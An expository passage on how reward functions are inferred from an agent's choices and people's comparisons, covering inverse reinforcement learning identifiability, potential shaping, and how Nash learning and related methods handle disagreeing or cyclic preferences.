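If an agent chooses well in every environment, we can measure what it values the same way we measured the dog trainer's utilities. We build an environment where the agent must choose between outcome X for certain and a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. If it switches to the lottery when the chance of the best outcome reaches 0.7, then X is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

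Repeating this for every outcome gives numbers that predict the agent's other choices. For example, the agent should prefer X to a coin flip between the best outcome and one worth 0.3, because the coin flip is worth only 0.65.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a procedure. They assume that the agent maximises a reward that depends only on the state, and that an experimenter can decide where each action leads:

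1. Put the states in pairs, and let the agent choose which state of each pair to stay in. Pair up the winners and repeat until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in a similar way.
2. In each of the other states, let the agent choose between staying there and a lottery that sends it permanently to the best or the worst state.
3. Adjust the odds after each choice, halving the range that contains the switching point.

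One environment can include all the pairs, or all the lotteries, at once. With 1,000 states, it takes ten environments to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven to determine the value of every other state to within 0.01.

The scale and zero point remain arbitrary, as with utilities. The procedure also cannot rule out that the agent values all states equally, because any behaviour would then be optimal.

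An experimenter who can only move walls learns less from each environment. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always heads for a cell $x$. It may value only $x$, or it may also value another cell, $y$, a little less. The experimenter then moves the walls so that $x$ is 11 steps away and $y$ is four, and the agent goes to $y$. If a reward loses a fifth of its value with every step of delay, $y$ must be worth at least 21% as much as $x$.

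They also simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After observing the agent in a single maze, even the best of the methods they tried misjudged some cell by more than 5 on average. Choosing further mazes to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible was effective. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to narrow down the reward, with the aim of generalising to new tasks.

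An agent that acts partly at random reveals more, because the frequency of an action shows how strongly the agent prefers it. Cao and colleagues study agents that maximise reward plus entropy. Suppose such an agent has two actions. Compared with the second, the first pays $x$ more now and $y$ more on the next step, when the task ends. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an entropy weight of 1, the agent takes the first action 93.1% of the time, which means that

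$$x + 0.9y = 2.6.$$

This equation has many solutions, including $x = 2.6$ and $y = 0$. Another agent with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5 takes the first action 73.1% of the time, so $x + 0.5y = 1$. The only solution to both equations is $x = -1$ and $y = 4$, so the first action loses 1 unit of reward now and gains 4 later.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that observing such agents with two discount factors, or in two environments, determines the reward up to an additive constant if the two cases differ enough. The scale of the reward is fixed because the entropy weight is known.

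### A reward that is not a part of the agent

These theorems assume that an agent maximises a reward and show how to identify that reward. They do not prove that every adaptable agent has one. That conclusion relies on the axioms of utility, and if an agent's choices violated them, its switching points might not predict its other choices.

Even if a reward function describes the agent perfectly, the agent may have no separate component that stores or computes it. The loop has 21 doors, each locked or unlocked, so there are 2,097,152 possible layouts. A table listing the best direction for every cell in every layout would produce the same behaviour as a planner with a reward function, without containing any rewards. If the table also listed the right choice for every lottery, an observer could calculate a reward function from the agent's choices, although nobody had put one in.

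The lottery argument therefore supports the claim that a system must represent a reward in some form. It doesn't give engineers a reason to train an explicit reward model if they can train a policy that works in every layout. But that policy may be harder to train, because it needs feedback from enough layouts to generalise to the rest, while a planner with a map needs to know only where the goal is.

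### When people plan badly

The lottery argument also assumes that the agent chooses well, and people often do not. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person's behaviour as the output of a planner, which turns her reward function into actions and includes all her biases. If we know nothing about the planner, any reward function is consistent with any behaviour. Someone who keeps pushing against the locked door may want to reach the goal but plan badly, or she may enjoy pushing doors. Someone who switches to the lottery at 0.7 may value the certain outcome at 0.7, or she may value it at 0.5 and treat a 70% chance as if it were 50%.

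Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily help, because a different planner can explain the new behaviour as well. Nor does choosing the simplest explanation, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person values nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour for every reward function.
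- Whatever she does has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Whatever she does has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

For any reasonable explanation, there is another that is about equally simple, in which the person wants the exact opposite and her planner minimises her reward. These results assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly.

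Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic explanation is more complex because it has to include the details of human bias. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this claim with examples but do not prove it.

To infer a reward, a method therefore needs an assumption about how people choose, such as the Bradley-Terry model, and it cannot learn that assumption from their behaviour alone. A developer who only wants to copy someone's behaviour in the same environment doesn't have to separate her reward from her planner, since all these explanations predict the same actions. The separation matters when the machine has to act in a new environment or outperform the person.

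### What one environment leaves open

Even if the agent plans well, its behaviour in a single environment is consistent with many reward functions. For agents that maximise reward plus entropy, Cao and colleagues prove that we can choose any value $v(s)$ for each state and find exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[v(s')\big],$$

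where λ is the entropy weight. With 20 states and two actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The policy provides only 20 independent numbers, so 20 remain free.

Some of this freedom is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a change called potential shaping never alters which policies are best. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, with zero for states where the task has ended, and changes the reward to

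$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

All the added terms cancel along a trajectory that finishes the task, except −Φ of the starting state, so the total reward of every route from the same start changes by the same amount. Let the potential be minus the distance to the goal in the loop maze, with all its doors unlocked and no discounting.

| Step | Original reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
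|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Between cells 10 and 11, both ten steps away | −1 | 0 | −1 |

From cell 3, the short route has a return of −3 under the original reward and the long route has a return of −18. Under the shaped reward, the returns are 0 and −15, so the short route is still better by 15.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited choices between lotteries over whole trajectories cannot rule out potential shaping, provided that the potential is the same in every starting state. The choices show what each trajectory is worth overall, but not how to divide that total between the steps.

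More environments with the same discount factor would not rule out shaping either, because shaping preserves the best policies in all of them. Amin and Singh, like Cao and colleagues, can identify the reward more precisely because they exclude rewards that depend on the next state.

A different ambiguity can cause serious errors in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the true reward for reaching either is 1. Rewards of 11 for A and −9 for B have the same average, so they explain the agent's behaviour equally well. If the environment changes so that the action leads to A 90% of the time, the true average is still 1, but the average under the other rewards is 9.

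Skalse and colleagues prove that such errors can be of any size. Whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose possible results have changed, some reward function matches them in the new environment and still fits the behaviour in the old one perfectly. The result covers any data that could come from the action values $Q$, including an expert's demonstrations.

Comparisons of outcomes avoid this problem, because people see A and B separately. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, unlimited comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward for every possible transition, but they give no information about transitions that are not yet possible. Before anyone locks a door in the maze, no clip can show an agent pushing against a locked one. A reward model has to generalise from ordinary steps to give that push a reward of −1. If it gave the push a reward of 0,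 a planner would leave the agent at the door, since the agent would lose up to 20 points by walking round.

### When an advantage passes for a reward

The potential in the table is also the value of each state under the best policy, so the shaped reward equals the optimal advantage. A reward model learns this advantage if people judge clips by regret.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* shows that using advantages as rewards is harmless if they are exact and the environment stays the same. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. The highest possible return from any state is therefore 0, whatever the discount factor, and the agent can reach it by always taking the action with the highest advantage.

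In small simulated grids, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned faster from the advantages than from the true reward, because the immediate score showed which action was best. Taking the action with the highest learned advantage worked even better and required no reinforcement learning. The paper also uses this idea to explain why chatbots can be trained successfully by maximising the score of each reply and ignoring the rest of the conversation, as developers often do. This approach is correct if the score is an advantage, though it would be short-sighted if the score were a reward.

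Errors in the learned advantages can lead to bad behaviour when attempts vary in length. Comparisons of equally long clips do not determine the zero point, so all the values in the maze might be 1.1 too high. A step towards the goal and a step back would then gain 0.2 in total, and the agent would do best by never finishing, like the dog that gained a point for every step. In general, an agent avoids finishing if it can repeat a loop with a positive total, and it finishes even when it should not if every loop has a negative total.

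One remedy is to include clips that continue after the task ends, with a reward of 0 for the extra steps. In the simulations, this moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Taking the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem because adding a constant to every value does not change which is highest.

Even exact advantages can lead an agent to act badly when the environment changes. In the original maze, moving from cell 1 towards the goal has an advantage of 0. If someone locks the door and the agent treats the old advantages as rewards, it gets 0 for every push and −19 for walking the long way round, so it keeps pushing. The shaped reward is still correct if a program calculates it from the cell where the agent actually ends up. A push that leaves the agent in cell 1 does not change the potential, so its reward is −1. The two functions agree on every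 step that was possible in the original maze, so a developer could not determine from that maze's feedback alone which one the model had learned.

### Inspecting and reusing a reward

An explicit reward model can score outcomes that the current policy never produces. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a 2024 Interconnects newsletter post, recommends using this to test for bias. A developer can write two answers that express opposing views and compare their scores, without having a model generate any text. The same test works with the implicit reward of a policy trained with DPO, but the developer also needs the reference policy.

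A reward model's scores can be hard to interpret. In the post's example, a public reward model gave "I love to" a score of 2.17, "I love to walk" −0.39, and "I love to walk the dog" 2.31. The post notes that rewards for incomplete responses vary wildly, so these scores may be weak evidence of how the model scores finished ones.

Developers can reuse an explicit reward model to train a different policy or to plan in a changed environment. They can also reuse a policy by training it further, but this may need a different amount of new feedback. Suppose the maze's reward model wrongly assigns a reward of 0 to pushing against a locked door. If the model generalises, a few comparisons between pushing and walking might correct this for every door, and the planner would then find the new route from every cell. With direct training, the feedback would have to reverse the policy's direction in ten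 cells, and the next locked door could require more feedback.

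## What can be learned when people disagree or their preferences form a cycle?

The methods so far have mostly assumed that one reward function explains all the feedback. Developers of language models usually pool comparisons from many people, who may want different things. Suppose three raters rank three answers to the same prompt:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
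| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three raters rank options A, B and C from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would describe any one rater's ranking. But two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences violate the transitivity axiom even though each rater's own preferences satisfy it. No reward function can represent the majority preferences, because it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A.

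A reward model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons gives every answer the same reward. It therefore predicts a 50% to 50% split for each comparison, although the true split is 67% to 33%. The second stage then leaves the reference policy unchanged, as does DPO.

A small change in the data can upset this balance. If the share of people who prefer A to B rises to 70%, the fitted rewards become 0.044 for A, 0 for C and −0.044 for B. With a uniform reference policy, the best policy gives A 49% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99% of the time at β = 0.01, although two thirds of people still prefer C to A.

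### The von Neumann winner

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, look for a mix of answers that no single answer beats. Let $P(a,b)$ be the chance that people prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the chance that they prefer $b$ to $a$. A mix that gives each answer $a$ with probability $w(a)$ is a von Neumann winner if

$$\sum_a w(a)\,P(a,b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every answer } b.$$

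In the three-rater example, every $P(a,b)$ between different answers is ⅓ or −⅓. The conditions for opponents A, B and C are

$$\frac{w(C)-w(B)}{3} \ge 0, \qquad \frac{w(A)-w(C)}{3} \ge 0, \qquad \frac{w(B)-w(A)}{3} \ge 0.$$

So $w(C) \ge w(B) \ge w(A) \ge w(C)$. All three must be equal, and the von Neumann winner picks each answer with probability $1/3$.

A von Neumann winner always exists. It is a strategy for a game in which two players each name an answer and the payoff is $P(a,b)$. The rules are the same for both players, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a random strategy that at least breaks even on average against any opponent. If one answer beats every other, that answer is the only von Neumann winner. When 70% of people prefer A to B, the mix becomes 31% A, 31% B and 38% C, so a small change in opinion causes a small change in the mix.

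Duplicate answers can distort a reward model's ranking, but they don't affect the von Neumann winner. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if every pair of answers is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against the others, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer A to C and 85% prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 65% and B's is 62.5%. Adding an exact copy of C to the data raises A's average to 66.7% and B's to 70%, so the reward model ranks B first, although nobody has changed their mind and most people prefer A to B. The von Neumann winner is A in both cases.

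### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to language models. The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that people prefer the first. The method then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Each player's payoff includes the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which ensures that exactly one equilibrium exists.

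Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy to create an opponent.
2. Make each response more or less probable according to how often it beats that opponent.

If η is the step size and β the weight of the penalty, the opponent $\tilde\pi_t$ and the next policy are

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big),$$

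where $P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to a response from the opponent. Suppose the policy for the three raters starts at 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, the reference policy is uniform, η is 1 and β is 0.1. After one round the policy is 49% A, 29% B and 22% C, which is closer to a third each.

The blending matters because a policy that plays against itself can go round in circles. If it mostly gives A, then C wins more often, so C becomes common, which favours B, and B in turn favours A. In many such algorithms only the average of all past policies settles down, and storing past policies is expensive for a language model. Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD's latest policy converges. With suitable step sizes, its divergence from the equilibrium after $T$ rounds is at most

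$$\frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

When β is 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds. The proof assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for each response and that the preference probabilities are known.

Munos and colleagues tested a neural-network version of Nash learning on summarising Reddit posts, with a larger language model as the judge. The best version trained against a mixture of the current model and the starting model, with one eighth of the weight on the starting model. It won 60% of comparisons with a two-stage baseline, which learned a reward model and then optimised against it. Against the same baseline, pure self-play won 49% and training against the starting model alone won 15%. The researchers say these results don't establish that Nash learning is better, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality and they did little tuning.

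### Self-play with win rates

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the game to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), needs no reward model and only one policy:

1. The policy makes an attempt at the task.
2. A person or a preference model compares the attempt with each of its 10 to 100 most recent predecessors.
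3. The attempt's win rate becomes its reward, divided equally among its steps.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy, and the new attempt replaces the oldest one in the queue.

Training one policy is enough because the game is symmetric, so two players who started with the same policy and learned in the same way would always make the same changes. The guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds. For a typical learning rule, the largest margin by which any other policy could beat this average halves when the number of rounds quadruples. If one policy clearly beats all the others, doubling the number of rounds is enough to halve the margin.

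In a test with three groups whose combined preferences formed a cycle, SPO found the von Neumann winner almost exactly. Using a reward model that was continually updated during training usually led the policy to choose a single option.

In another test, a simulated robot had to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the reward in the last quarter of each attempt below a limit. A robot moving at a steady pace could not collect more than four times the limit. SPO consistently exceeded that total by having the robot go fast and then slow down, while the reward-model method often struggled to exceed it. That reward model scored each step separately, so the result reflects a Markov reward's lack of memory of earlier steps, not a weakness of all reward models.

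When one true reward determined the comparisons, SPO matched or outperformed the reward model. But when some of the answers were reversed at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, because a reward model averages out errors while SPO uses each answer directly. A program made all the judgements in these tests. Having people compare every attempt with at least ten others would be expensive.

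### Are the payoffs still rewards?

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show how to solve both kinds of problem with existing reinforcement-learning methods. If people's choices come from a reward function, a program can convert comparisons into rewards as the learner needs them:

1. The program keeps a set of candidate reward functions that fit the answers so far.
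2. When the learner asks for the reward of an attempt, the program checks how much the candidates disagree about that attempt's value relative to one fixed attempt.
3. If they nearly agree, it returns their value without asking anyone.
4. Otherwise, people compare the two attempts many times. The program converts the share of votes into a reward and discards the candidates that no longer fit.

The learner then needs no more attempts than it would with the true rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the reward functions are and how accurate the rewards must be, but not on the number of attempts. The theorem assumes that developers know the formula linking rewards to choices and that people's choices always depend on the size of a difference in reward. Without these assumptions, the best policy can be impossible to identify, as it was when error-free comparisons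 did not reveal the size of a gamble's loss.

When no reward function explains people's choices, Wang and colleagues set up a game between two players, each acting in a separate copy of the environment. The payoff is the probability that people prefer the first player's attempt to the second's, and an equilibrium policy for either player is a von Neumann winner. If people judge only the final state, each player can use an existing algorithm for rewards that change from one attempt to the next, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

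The learner still maximises a number, but each number is for a pair of attempts instead of a single attempt. Scoring pairs is more flexible but requires more numbers. For 1,000 attempts, a reward function has 999 independent differences, while a table of win probabilities has 499,500 entries. SPO's win rate gives each attempt its own number, but that number changes whenever the policy changes.

### How common are cycles?

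The ability to handle cycles matters little if cycles are rare. When three raters each rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under random rankings, this probability approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But people's rankings are not random. Most people would prefer a correct answer to gibberish, and such shared opinions make cycles less likely. A cycle among poor answers also does no harm if one good answer beats them all.

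*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports at least one cycle in each of 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The options were language models, and the "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and output length rather than human judges. Cycles were easy to find because a subject counted if any three of the six measures produced a cycle among any three models.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' repeated choices as the result of mixing several consistent rankings. A single language model used as a judge could therefore produce the same kind of cycle as three disagreeing raters.

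Dudík and colleagues say that problems in which no option beats all the others arise regularly in practice, and their main examples are search engines and recommender systems. None of these results shows how often cycles affect the best answers in human feedback on language models.

### How pooling hides the strength of a preference

Disagreement can cause trouble without a cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, or use the space for something else. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and value the two answers as follows:

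| Users | Share | Value of grant information | Value of other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Low income | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.52 | 0.40 |

Grant information is better on average, but if users always choose the answer they value more, 80% choose the other content. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the other content 1.39 higher. The comparisons would be the same if the high-income users barely cared, because each choice counts once regardless of how strong the preference is.

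As in the gamble example, random errors in people's choices preserve some of this information. Suppose each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model that multiplies the difference in value by a number $b$, so that a higher $b$ means more consistent choices.

| $b$ | Share of choices for grant information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% |
| 5 | 50.1% |
| 10 | 41.5% |
| 20 | 29.5% |
| No errors | 20.0% |

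Nash learning does not solve this problem. With only two answers, the von Neumann winner is the one chosen more often, so at $b = 10$ it is the other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Ratings would give that order if everyone used the same scale.

A voting rule also gives raters a reason to misreport. Under the Borda count, a rater who wants answer A to win can help A by marking its closest rival as worse than answers she likes less.

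As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer, which is wide where people disagree. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which raters had judged which. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot.

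| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging answers by the low end of the range favours those that hardly anyone dislikes. This is useful for safety, but in the college example it would penalise the answer about grants if people disagreed about that one most. The team tested the reward models but did not train chatbots with them.

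### How much value can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use a method's distortion to measure the loss from pooling. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average value to the average value of the policy the method finds with unlimited comparisons. They assume that every person's values lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same $b$. In the college example at $b = 10$, choosing the other content gives a ratio of 0.52/0.40, or 1.3.

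The following table gives the bounds for large $b$. In the last column, both the policy and the best possible policy must stay within the same fixed divergence of the reference policy.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on divergence | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method and DPO | At least about $b$, at most of order $b^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $b$ |
| Nash learning | About $b/2$ | About $b/2$ |
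| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about $b/2$ | At least about $b/2$ |

The exact figure for Nash learning is

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

which is 1.08 at $b = 1$, 2.5 at $b = 5$ and 5.0 at $b = 10$.

An example shows why no method can do better. Suppose $b$ is 10 and 4.76% of people value A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. All comparisons then come out 50–50, because the minority's near-certain votes for A balance the majority's slight tendency to vote against it. Yet A is worth 0.0476 on average, and every other answer is worth 0.0095, about a fifth as much. Nothing in the data distinguishes A, so if there are many answers, any method will probably miss it. Several comparisons from each person might reveal the minority, but Gölz and colleagues prove that even then the limit applies to the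 two-stage method and Nash learning.

Nash learning reaches this limit because its policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average value. A policy with a much lower average value could not do that. Even if a majority preferred it, their preference would have to be so weak that the minority's stronger votes would outweigh it.

The exponential result for the two-stage method comes from an extreme example. Suppose $b$ is 10 and one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and the other answers at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. A's average value is 500 times B's, but people choose B over C slightly more often (0.025% of the time) than they choose A over C (0.022%).

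If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model therefore ranks B above A. Suppose the reference policy hardly ever gives C, and the limit on divergence keeps the trained policy from giving it much more often. The second stage then chooses B over A. Nash learning compares A and B directly, and people prefer A to B 73% of the time.

For this to happen, C has to be about 21,000 times as common in the data as A or B. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss can occur when the compared answers come from the reference policy, as Song and colleagues assumed in their work on coverage. The advantage of Nash learning is also a worst-case result, and the two methods may often do equally well.

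### One mixed answer or several separate ones?

A mix of answers can leave people worse off than a compromise. Suppose the three-rater example has a fourth answer, D, and the rankings are A-B-D-C, B-C-D-A and C-A-D-B. Each rater values their first answer at 1, their second at 0.9, D at 0.8 and their last at 0. A, B and C each beat D by two votes to one, so the von Neumann winner never includes D. The winner's average value is 0.63, because each rater gets a worthless answer a third of the time, while D would give everyone 0.8. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons also ranks D last. To find the compromise, either method would need information about how strongly the raters prefer one answer to another.

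If the machine knows who is asking, it doesn't need to mix answers. Each of the three raters has an ordinary reward function, and a separate policy for each would give all three their favourite answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user, each of which values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any single mix of the two answers has an average value of 0.5, while giving each type its preferred answer raises the average to 1.

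Training separately for each group becomes harder when groups overlap. Ten groups can overlap in up to 1,023 combinations, and many of these would have few comparisons. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one policy that takes a user's group memberships as input. They prove that, with enough data, no fixed mix of answers beats this policy on average in any of the groups. The number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. If that share is 1%, training needs ten times as many people in total as if it is 10%.

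In every group, the policy's distortion is at most the figure for Nash learning, and it approaches 1 if nearly all members share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give. The team tested this by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one mix for everyone.

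This method needs no reward function, but it requires knowing which groups matter and who belongs to them. The chatbot could give grant information to low-income students if they told it their income. When the relevant difference between people is unknown, or one answer has to serve everyone, someone still has to decide how to weigh a strong preference of a few people against a weak preference of many.
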